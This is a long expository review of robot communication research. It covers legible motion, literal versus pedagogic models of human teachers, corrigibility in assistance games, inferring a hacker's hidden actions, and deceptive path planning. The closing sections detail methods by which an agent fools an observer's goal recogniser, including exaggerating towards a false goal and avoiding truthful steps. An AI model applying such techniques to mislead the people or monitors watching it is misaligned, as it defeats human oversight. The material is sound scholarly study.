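Even an accurate model of the observer helps little if the robot communicates something the observer doesn't need to know. A pedestrian meeting a robot in a hallway cares much more about which side it will pass on than about where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared signalling the passing side with signalling the destination in a purpose-built hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Each of 45 people walked back and forth putting stickers on boards at either end, while a wheeled robot approached from the opposite direction.

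Every participant encountered five versions of the robot, in varying order:

- The "destination" robot made clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- The "fixed side" robot signalled a passing side chosen at random.
- The "adaptive side" robot signalled whichever side the person seemed less likely to take.
- The "social momentum" robot used an earlier method that reinforces whichever passing arrangement is already emerging.
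- The "no signal" robot only avoided collisions and tried to make progress.

The researchers measured how smoothly people walked and asked them to rate the robot. They also calculated how long before the closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, and how much of the collision avoidance the robot had done.

| Robot | Competence rating (1–9) | Clear passing course, seconds before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance |
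|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Signalling the destination was no better than not signalling at all. The theory would predict this, since the robot always went to the far end and participants already knew where it was going. Rewarding the robot for driving straight there also kept it in the participants' way, and some complained that it "ignored my location". People changed speed less abruptly around all three robots that signalled a side than around the other two.

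It is less clear how much of the benefit came from communication. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly across the five versions. The researchers added the two measures of avoidance after the main analysis, and a robot can improve both just by moving aside early, whether or not the person infers anything. The adaptive robots also accommodated the person's apparent preference, which may have helped independently of signalling. The fixed-side robot is the best test of signalling alone, because its random choices often broke the usual convention about which side to pass on. It produced earlier and smoother passing than a robot that gave no signal, but people rated it no more competent.

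In other tasks the robot reveals its guess about a person's goal rather than a goal of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the user wants and helps to reach it. A user who can't tell what the robot has guessed has to keep steering in case it is wrong. The robot therefore chooses movements that would be much more probable for its guessed object than for the object most easily confused with it.

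They first tested this in a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together. Halfway through each attempt, participants said which object they thought the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, close to chance, and 96% with moderately legible assistance. The strongest setting raised this to 99%, but some people found it too assertive, and average ratings of collaboration were no higher than at the moderate setting.

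In a second test, 15 people used a real arm. Legible assistance cut their joystick effort by 27% and lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. That seems worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. A forceful movement would then expose the mistake sooner but might also be harder to overrule.

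### Distracted observers

Most work on legibility assumes that the observer is paying attention. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by λ, the inverse of the β used for neutral agents. Suppose the robot's movement fits one passing side better than the other, with a cost difference of 2. The observer gives the better-fitting side a probability of 0.88 when λ = 1, but only 0.62 when λ = 4. The probability approaches 0.5 as λ grows. On this model, a robot facing a distracted person would have to exaggerate its movement more to make its intended side equally clear.

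Their second study put 45 new participants in the same hallway, who listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They met three of the robots: social momentum, adaptive side and no signal. The researchers compared the results with those of the undistracted participants in the first study.

Distracted people reported about twice as much mental demand and walked more slowly. They no longer rated the robots significantly differently, but they still moved differently around them. They were on a clear passing course 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with the social momentum robot, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side robot and 0.81 seconds with the robot that gave no signal. They also changed speed less abruptly around the social momentum robot than around the one that gave no signal.

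Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. They found no evidence of this, though distracted people still benefited. They suggest that distracted pedestrians may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. The robots may also have been easier to walk past because they got out of the way. The experiment did not test whether robots should adjust to inattention, because it did not compare different values of λ.

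### Movement compared with lights, text and sound

A robot can also tell people what it is going to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared the options using videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short clips and predicted what the robot would do next, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first.

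| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

Without a signal, people were about as accurate as random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six possible answers. Body movement tripled their accuracy but slightly lowered their average confidence, from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. Adding a matching signal to text, speech or lights did not make predictions more accurate.

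The design of the comparison favoured words over movement. The written and spoken phrases included "turning left", which was almost identical to one of the answers, and online viewers had a clear view of an enlarged display and no street noise. The body movements drew on animation principles, and the researchers had not optimised them for legibility. Movement also needs no shared language or extra hardware. Still, where a robot can display a short phrase that people can read, these results give little reason to rely on movement alone.

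## Agents that teach, and observers that expect to be taught

An actor that wants to be understood gives its observer extra evidence, because the observer can also learn from what the actor chose not to do. Someone at dinner who asks "Can you reach the salt?" almost certainly wants the salt. Someone who asks "Are you able to reach the salt?" is more likely to be asking about the hearer's reach, since a person who wanted the salt would have used the ordinary wording. The inference works only if the speaker chose the words with the hearer in mind. A speaker who is still learning English may use the second wording to ask for the salt and be misunderstood.

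### Recognising what a speaker means

*A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) describes a program that simulated an information clerk at a railway station. The program can interpret "Do you know the secret?" in two ways. It can use keyhole recognition, treating the words as a plain yes-or-no question, inferring that the speaker would probably like to hear the secret, and offering it to be helpful. Or it can use intended recognition, concluding that the speaker meant the question as a request and expected the hearer to realise this.

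The program prefers the intended reading when there is one clear candidate. If the hearer could reach several conflicting conclusions, the speaker could not have counted on the hearer reaching the right one, so the program takes the question literally. Someone who asks "Do you believe that the train is late?" might be hinting that it is late or that it isn't, so the program treats this as a question. With "Do you know that the train is late?", the speaker can only sensibly be hinting that it is late, so the program treats this as news. The program cannot distinguish the two questions about the salt, because its rules ignore wording.

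Context can also cancel a hint. Perrault and Allen imagine an employer who tells a room of job applicants that she wants to know how many can write a certain program, and then asks each of them, "Can you write it?" She is asking only about ability, so an applicant who starts writing the program has mistaken her question for a request.

Israel and Sidner (1981) observe in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* that a speaker may state only a goal and leave the hearer to work out what to do about it. The hearer's reply can then show whether this worked. Philip Cohen (1980) constructed an example in *Signalling the Interpretation of Indirect Speech Acts* in which an expert uses a teletype to help a novice assemble a toy water pump. The expert writes that they need a clear bent tube for the bottom hole, and the novice answers, "OK, it's done." Her "it" refers to an action that the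 expert never mentioned, so she must have taken the statement as a request. If she had written that she had put the tube on, the expert could not have told whether she had taken it that way.

### A reward that only the human knows

Robotics researchers met the same issue when teaching robots by demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone act and infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person values them. The usual method assumes the person is simply performing the task well. But making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do if something goes wrong.

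*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because both are rewarded according to what the human actually wants, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and neither needs a separate incentive.

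In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value | Robot responds with | Value | Total |
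|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making two staples earns the human the most on their own task, but it suggests a strong preference for staples. Making one of each lowers the human's own reward by 0.02, but gains the pair about 4.1 from the robot's better-informed choice. In general, two staples lead to a total reward of 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry it is better than two paperclips whenever θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would never prefer one of each, and would be indifferent only when θ is exactly 0.5.

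Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human moved around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then collected reward from a random starting point. When the human performed the task expertly, it went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When teaching, it also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations, even though it still assumed it was watching an expert perform the task.

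They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* gives a reason to doubt this. People may find it easier to perform a complicated task well than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns. If some people teach and others don't, the robot's designer has to decide which to assume.

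### Literal and pedagogic

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a human is literal or pedagogic. They define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot, each building on the one before. Here d is a demonstration, r is a reward function, and all reward functions and demonstrations have equal priors.

- The literal human acts only for the task: H₀(d | r) ∝ e^(r(d)), where r(d) is the reward that the demonstration earns.
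- The literal robot assumes that the human is literal: R₀(r | d) ∝ H₀(d | r).
- The pedagogic human chooses demonstrations that will inform the literal robot: H₁(d | r) ∝ R₀(r | d).
- The pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic: R₁(r | d) ∝ H₁(d | r).

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed, and the grass and pavement routes are equally good when both are allowed. In that case, a literal human uses each route half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

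Suppose the robot starts with equal priors and sees the person take the pavement. For the literal robot, the probability that grass is allowed is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or one third. The pedagogic robot gives it a probability of zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was not teaching, the pedagogic robot has ruled out a possibility that may well be true.

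A probability of zero is the extreme case, in which the human always picks the clearest demonstration. The formula for H₁ describes a less consistent teacher, who walks on the grass three times out of four when it is allowed. A robot that expects this teacher gives "grass allowed" a probability of one fifth after seeing the human walk on the pavement. Milli and Dragan note that the reasoning could continue, with a human who teaches the pedagogic robot and a robot that expects this. Each further round makes a walk on the pavement stronger evidence that grass is forbidden, and the probability of "grass allowed" falls to one seventh, then one ninth.

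### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan proved a ranking of the four possible pairs. Let U(H, R) be the reward that a human and a robot earn together. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for the pedagogic human, so replacing it with the literal robot cannot help.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, since she changed her behaviour to suit that robot.
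3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for the literal human, so replacing it with the pedagogic robot cannot help.

A pedagogic robot paired with a literal human therefore does no better than any other pairing. The proof covers every game in which the human and robot share a payoff. It requires the robot to respond optimally to the kind of human it expects, but the human can be irrational to any degree as long as her teaching is no worse than not teaching.

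Suppose the robot in the grass example must later cross a lawn on its own. The shortcut over the grass earns 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, and the pavement earns nothing (these payoffs are invented). After seeing the human use the pavement, the pedagogic robot stays on the pavement, but the literal robot still takes the shortcut, because a one-third chance of gaining 3 points outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1.

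| Robot | Human | Points if allowed | Points if forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The ranking holds, but it is a weaker argument for literal robots than it first appears, because it shows only that the literal robot has the better worst case, here 1 point against 0.75. In this example, wrongly expecting help loses fewer points than failing to notice it. The pedagogic robot earns 0.25 less than it could have when the human is literal, while the literal robot earns 0.5 less than it could have when the human is pedagogic. If more than a third of people teach, the pedagogic robot does better on average.

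In some games, neither mistake does any harm. In the paperclip example, both robots would respond identically to every demonstration. How much a designer should worry about the wrong assumption therefore depends on the task and on how people actually behave.

### What people do when they teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence on people. It reports two experiments with 60 participants each. In the simpler one, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Those trying to show a partner the reward's location tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals early, much as robots do when they move legibly.

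The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost participants 2 points when they stepped on it, so there were eight possible reward functions. The researchers told participants which colours were safe and paid them two cents per point. Some participants earned points only for their own route to the goal. The others also earned whatever a partner would later score on a different grid after watching their route as a demonstration. Two participants' data were incomplete, which left 58 participants.

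People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it went out of their way to visit several safe colours, and stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones would have served as well. They also walked in loops, returning to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. None of this significantly reduced their earnings, since safe tiles carried no penalty. Teaching may be less common when it leaves the teacher worse off.

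Looping looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know it is a lesson. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry meaning because actor and observer both understand that the actor is trying to convey something. But an observer can benefit without this understanding. Ho, Littman and colleagues gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It learned the rewards more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it.

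### When the robot expected a lesson

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the demonstrations from the tile experiment. Their literal and pedagogic robots each watched a demonstration and guessed which of eight reward functions was the true one, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The pedagogic robot assumed that the human valued both the points on the grid and every increase in the literal robot's confidence in the right answer. Milli and Dragan set the parameters of this human model to the values that Ho's group had found to fit the real demonstrations best.

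As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot was expected to be more accurate than the literal robot with people who were teaching, but it was slightly less accurate. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that assuming people are teaching helps or harms accuracy when they are. In simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot.

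Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people who try to teach do so inconsistently. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were asked to teach. When they simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

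They also tried a model in which each person switches between literal and pedagogic actions. The best single estimate was that people choose pedagogically half the time. When every simulated person did this, the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had their own estimated rate, its accuracy was 90%, which suggests that the robot has more trouble when people differ in how often they choose pedagogically.

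This accounts for only part of the result. As Milli and Dragan acknowledge, a drop of about ten percentage points would still leave the pedagogic robot ahead of the literal one. Real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and these departures hurt the pedagogic robot's performance more. That seems plausible, since the pedagogic robot draws conclusions from what people didn't do, and people fail to do things for many reasons. Someone may keep off a safe purple tile because they are in a hurry or have forgotten about it.

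Milli and Dragan prove that one model of people can predict their actions better than another and still be worse for inferring their goals. They also gave the robot a model that mixes literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the demonstrations far better than the purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but it did not improve the robot's guesses.

Their proof uses nine actions, three from someone with goal A and six from someone with goal B. Three of the nine are of a kind that either goal can produce, and two of those three came from B. An accurate model gives this kind of action a probability of one third under each goal, so an observer with equal priors who sees it learns nothing. A less accurate model raises its probability under B to two thirds. The observer then gives B a probability of two thirds, which matches the real proportion. This happens because the model's error compensates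 for the observer's priors, which are equal even though B is twice as common as A in the data. With the right priors, the accurate model would also be better for inference. The proof therefore shows that a model that predicts actions better can be worse for inferring goals, but it does not fully explain what went wrong with the tiles.

Milli and Dragan suggest designing simpler robots that people find easier to teach, instead of robots that read more into what people do.

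### A robot that nobody can correct

In a reply, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue that the literal robot has a more serious problem. They consider a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner has one more to place. The human wants either a "wide" shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

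A literal human who wants the wide shape must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. When the literal robot sees a block go to the side, its probability for the wide shape rises from its prior b to:

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot puts its own block on top. With a prior of 0.25, for example, the probability reaches only 0.4. If the human instead places her block on top, the wide shape becomes impossible, so she has no move that achieves it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, by which they mean that its user cannot correct its mistaken belief in time.

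The pedagogic robot avoids this. A human who wants the tall shape can always place her block on top, because the order doesn't matter to her. Placing it at the side can therefore signal the wide shape, and a robot that expects her to reason this way will respond by placing its own block there too. One round of such reasoning provably gives the best possible result in any game where every goal has its own signal and the human can signal without doing worse at the task. In these games the robot can also compute its strategy quickly, whereas the general problem is usually too hard to solve.

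They argue that this benefit does not depend on whether the robot's model of the human is accurate, because the robot responds more to what the human does. But Milli and Dragan's ranking still applies. With a prior of 0.25 for the wide shape, the literal robot builds the right shape 75% of the time, whether the human is literal or pedagogic. The pedagogic robot always succeeds with a pedagogic human, but only 62.5% of the time with a literal one, because half of the literal humans who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. However, a person can learn to work with the pedagogic robot. Once she knows that it takes the side to mean "wide", she can get either shape, whereas practice would not help her with the literal robot.

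Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only by calculation, so whether people would learn this is an open question. Their analysis suggests one obstacle. The pedagogic human in the model chooses her signal by imagining a literal robot. If that robot almost always acts on its most probable goal, she expects to end up with the tall shape whatever she does, and has very little reason to prefer the side. Her signal is then reliable only if she acts extremely precisely on small differences. A real person who believes that the robot won't respond to a signal may not bother to give one.

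Teachers can also be wrong about what the learner already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) deals with robots that learn from several people, each of whom teaches by choosing pairs of options and marking the better one. Well-chosen pairs teach more than the questions a robot would pick for itself, but only if the teacher knows what the robot still has to learn. That knowledge goes out of date whenever someone else teaches the robot. In the proposed solution, the robot reports what it has understood by offering its own preference pairs, chosen to correct the teacher's beliefs about what it knows. Cohen's novice did something similar when she said "OK, it's done" to the expert.

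## Agents that hide their actions or mislead

An agent can try to keep its goal secret by hiding its actions or by acting in full view in a way that misleads the observer. A burglar who cuts the wire to a security camera is hiding his actions, and the observer has to work out what happened while the camera was off. A burglar who arrives with a ladder and a bucket, like a window cleaner, is misleading the neighbours. They may see everything he does until he climbs inside, but they misinterpret it because they reasonably believe that people with ladders and buckets are usually cleaning windows.

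### Working out what happened out of sight

Hidden actions often leave traces, and Geib and Goldman use two kinds of trace to track computer intruders. Some actions are possible only after others, so a defender who sees a late step knows that the earlier steps happened. Other actions have effects that are harder to hide than the actions themselves. For example, a country might build a nuclear weapon in secret but would struggle to hide a test.

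Their recogniser relies on a small library of hacking plans. A thief scans the system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains administrator rights, steals data and cleans up. A vandal scans, breaks in, alters a web page and cleans up. A third goal, gathering information, also involves a scan. Cleaning up deletes the event logs, and the defender can see that they are gone. The library fixes only part of the order of these steps. For example, a hacker must break in before gaining administrator rights, but can clean up before or after gaining them.

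Given some observations, the recogniser works as follows:

1. Add every action that must have come before an observed action.
2. Add an action to explain each visible effect that the observed actions don't explain.
3. Build every sequence that contains all these actions, obeys the library's ordering rules and stays within a set limit on the number of unseen actions.
4. Work out which goals could have led to each sequence, and use the probabilities of the sequences to get a posterior for each goal.

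Suppose the defender sees only a hacker gaining administrator rights and then altering a web page. No single goal in the library explains both actions, so the hacker is almost certainly pursuing theft and vandalism together. Each plan needs its own scan and break-in, so the defender can infer four hidden actions from the two observed.

In Geib and Goldman's main example, the defender sees a break-in and then finds the logs missing. The example allows at most three unseen actions. The break-in implies an earlier scan and the missing logs imply a clean-up, so the hacker could have taken only one other unseen action. That leaves nine possible sequences.

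| Further unseen action | Number of sequences | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| A second scan | 4 | Two goals at once |
| Gaining administrator rights | 2 | Theft |
| Altering a web page | 2 | Vandalism |

Theft and vandalism are equally likely in the example, because they have the same number of explanations and nothing else favours either. Combinations of two goals are much less likely.

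The hacker deleted the logs to remove evidence, but the missing logs prove that a clean-up took place. This doesn't help the defender tell theft from vandalism, since both plans include a clean-up. A careful hacker will try hardest to hide the steps that differ between the two plans, whereas a faulty sensor loses actions regardless of what they would have revealed.

The defender can sometimes learn about a hacker's goal from the absence of a report. Geib and Goldman point out that a scan is much more likely to go unnoticed than an attack that shuts the system down, and that it would be easy to give each action its own probability of going undetected. Suppose the hacker has certainly taken one further step, either gaining administrator rights for theft or altering a public web page for vandalism. If the first goes unnoticed nine times in ten and the second one time in ten (both figures are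 invented), then the absence of any report raises the probability of theft from 0.5 to 0.9.

The limit on unseen actions keeps the number of sequences manageable, but it also affects what the defender believes. With a limit of two, a defender who sees a break-in concludes that the hacker has not yet stolen anything, because stealing is the fourth step and the hacker can have taken at most three. If the hacker has taken more than two unseen actions, the data may already be stolen. Geib and Goldman suggest raising the limit in stages or replacing it with a probability for each number of unseen actions.

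Geib and Goldman also assume that every observation is true and in the right order. They acknowledge that this is doubtful when the actor is hostile. For example, a general who hears that enemy troops are massing somewhere must first ask whether the report is accurate. They propose adding a standard model of noisy observations, but that would only partly solve the problem, because it treats errors as random, and an opponent who plants false reports will choose ones that point to the wrong goal. They illustrated their method with worked examples but did not measure how often it identifies the right goal.

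### Misleading an observer who sees everything

Masters and Sardina study actors who conceal only their destination. They imagine a convoy taking an important person to one of five places. An enemy watches the convoy and will send an assassin ahead as soon as the destination is clear. The convoy can't avoid being seen, so it needs a route that keeps the enemy guessing wrong for as much of the journey as possible.

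The convoy plans such a route by running the enemy's goal recogniser itself, to keep the probability of its real goal low. A robot that moves legibly uses the same method to raise that probability. Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. They also take two terms from the general theory of deception. Simulation means showing a false goal, and dissimulation means hiding the real one. Here are three positions with invented probabilities.

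| Real goal | False goal 1 | False goal 2 | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Deceptive, by simulation |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Deceptive, by dissimulation alone |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Truthful |

They measure simulation by subtracting the real goal's probability from that of the leading false goal, which gives 0.5 in the top row. They measure dissimulation by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the goals are equally probable. Simulation sends the assassin to the wrong place, but an enemy left to guess by dissimulation may still guess right.

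Masters and Sardina cite earlier experiments with each. In one, drones scouted a route for ground troops by flying over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defender learned nothing from watching them. In another, squirrel-like robots that suspected they were being watched visited empty food stores as well as full ones. They kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not use this deception.

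A path that the observer can see in full always reveals the real goal by its end, because the actor stops there. Masters and Sardina therefore judge a path by its last deceptive point, after which the real goal stays the most probable one until the end. The number of steps before this point is a poor measure of how late it comes. Suppose a convoy can take one path that is deceptive until step 312 and then needs 200 more steps, or another that is deceptive until step 203 and then needs only 10 more. The second path is far more useful, because the convoy gets much closer to its destination before the enemy finds out where it is going. An actor could also increase the number of steps before the last deceptive point without limit by circling a false goal.

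They instead measure progress by "path completion", the cost of the best route from the start to the real goal minus the cost of the best route from the current position to that goal. If the destination is 20 km from the start and the convoy is now 5 km from it, path completion is 15 km, however far the convoy has driven.

### How close to the goal deception can last

An actor can get only so near its real goal before the observer favours that goal. The observer favours the goal with the lowest cost difference, which is the cost of reaching the goal from the actor's current position minus the cost of reaching it from the start. Let a be the cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a false goal, and c the cost between the two goals.

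Suppose the actor is on the best route between the goals, at a cost of r from the real one and therefore c − r from the false one. The two goals are equally probable when their cost differences are equal:

r − a = (c − r) − b

2r = c + a − b

r = (c + a − b) / 2

Once an agent comes within a certain distance of its real goal, that goal becomes more probable than the false one. Leaving the direct route between the two goals doesn't help, because a position off the route at the same distance from the real goal is at least as far from the false one, so the false goal looks no more likely from there.

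If both goals are 20 from the start and 10 from each other, r is 5. At that point the actor has completed three quarters of the journey, but both cost differences are −15 and the observer still can't tell the goals apart. One step nearer the real goal, the differences are −16 and −14, and with β = 1 the posterior for the real goal rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

By the same formula, a false goal farther from the start makes a better decoy if a and c stay the same. If the false goal is 28 from the start instead of 20, r falls to 1, so deception can last almost to the end. If it is only 12 from the start, r rises to 9. In the extreme case, b equals a + c, so the real goal lies on a best route to the false one. Then r is zero, and the actor reveals nothing until it stops. When there are several false goals, the one that gives the smallest r determines how long deception can last. On a grid, there may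 be no position at exactly distance r, so the actor has to use one slightly farther out.

All this assumes equal priors. If the observer starts out thinking the real goal is nine times as probable as the false one, the tipping point moves outwards, but only from 5 to about 6.1 when β = 1.

### Four ways to plan a deceptive path

Masters and Sardina compared four strategies. All four use the false goal with the smallest r, and in three of them the agent heads for the tipping point on the route between that goal and the real one.

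- "False goal first" goes all the way to the false goal and then turns towards the real one.
- "Straight to the tipping point" takes the cheapest route to the tipping point and then goes to the real goal.
- "Leaning" also aims for the tipping point, but prefers positions closer to the false goal when it has a choice.
- "No truthful steps" finds the cheapest route to the tipping point that never passes through a position where the real goal is the most probable.

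In the example with costs of 20, 20 and 10, going to the false goal first has a total cost of 30, which is 50% more than the direct route. On open ground, the route through the tipping point has a cost of about 24.4. It is deceptive up to that point because it runs midway between the goals, which keeps them equally likely to the observer. With obstacles and more goals, the same strategy may pass through positions that reveal the real goal.

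They tested these strategies on 50 problems using maps from computer games, with three false goals placed at random on each. They cut off every path at the distance from the real goal where deception becomes impossible, and checked how many paths were deceptive at various points before that cutoff.

| Strategy | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
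| Ordinary shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Straight to the tipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| Leaning | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| No truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest paths were often deceptive by accident, because routes to different goals overlap. Avoiding truthful steps made every path deceptive at every tested point, with paths about 15% longer than the shortest ones. Going to a false goal first was equally deceptive but made paths 74% longer. Going "straight to the tipping point" left between 8% and 38% of paths truthful at the tested points. Compared with that strategy, avoiding every truthful step added only 3.5 to the average path length.

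Finding these routes took nearly 7,000 times as long as finding an ordinary shortest path, because the planner recalculated the observer's probabilities at each position. Masters and Sardina suggest calculating them once for the whole map, which would make sense for an actor that travels there often.

The perfect score for "no truthful steps" was guaranteed because the planner rejected every position that would have revealed the goal to the observer's recogniser, and the researchers then scored the paths with the same kind of recogniser. The real finding is that this deception took little extra effort. Whether the paths would fool another observer depends on how closely that observer's way of inferring goals matches the recogniser's.

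Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive and assumes that actors take efficient routes. It also judges an actor only by its current position, so it keeps favouring a false destination until the tipping point, even after the convoy has driven up to it and carried on. A person who had watched the convoy would rule that destination out at once. Masters and Sardina defend the assumption of efficient routes for first encounters, but it has remained in use well beyond them. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still models the observer as passive and expecting optimal paths. Yet Cao, Xu and colleagues found in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) that existing methods fail against an observer that learns from earlier trips.

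### How people try to deceive

Human observers are a harder test because nobody knows exactly what they assume. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) first asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot with two possible targets. In 67% of cases they exaggerated, sending the robot conspicuously towards the wrong target before turning it to the right one. In 14% they switched back and forth between the targets, in 7% they simply sent the robot to the wrong one first, and in 5% they kept it midway between the two for as long as possible.

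The researchers then wrote a planner that could produce the three main strategies. It exaggerates by maximising the probability of the false target over the whole movement, which is legible motion aimed at the wrong goal. It stays ambiguous by keeping the two targets' probabilities as close as possible. It switches by making each target look likely in turn.

In an online test with 313 people, exaggeration misled observers most often, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model predicted this, because exaggeration is the only one of the three that keeps the real target improbable throughout. Ambiguity did better than expected. Although the robot was moving straight up the middle, a surprising number of people were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one side.

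One of the hand-drawn paths used a tactic that the planner lacked, making the robot hover around the false target before leaving it. In a separate test with 234 people, this path kept misleading observers after the planner's smoother path had begun to reveal the real target. At the last point tested, 65% of those watching the planner's path named the real target.

### Planners tested on people

To deceive an observer, an actor must guess how efficient the observer expects it to be. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) makes this expectation an adjustable setting in its model of the observer. If the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, the actor can mislead it by straying only slightly from the shortest routes. If the observer expects some wandering, the actor must go much closer to the false goal to have the same effect. If the observer expects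 almost random movement, it can't infer a goal from any path, honest or deceptive, so the actor takes the shortest one.

Their planner gives each position a penalty and finds the route with the lowest total. For exaggeration, the penalty is:

1 + P(real goal) − P(most probable false goal)

The penalty is therefore 0.5 at a position where the real goal has a probability of 0.2 and a false goal has 0.7, and it is 1 where the two are tied. For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities, so it is zero when all the goals are equally likely. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) describes these two types of deception as the common ones in the field.

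Savas and colleagues express the problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably, so their planner finds the best route on the whole map. Dragan's planner starts from the shortest path and improves it in small steps, so it can miss a better route on the far side of an obstacle.

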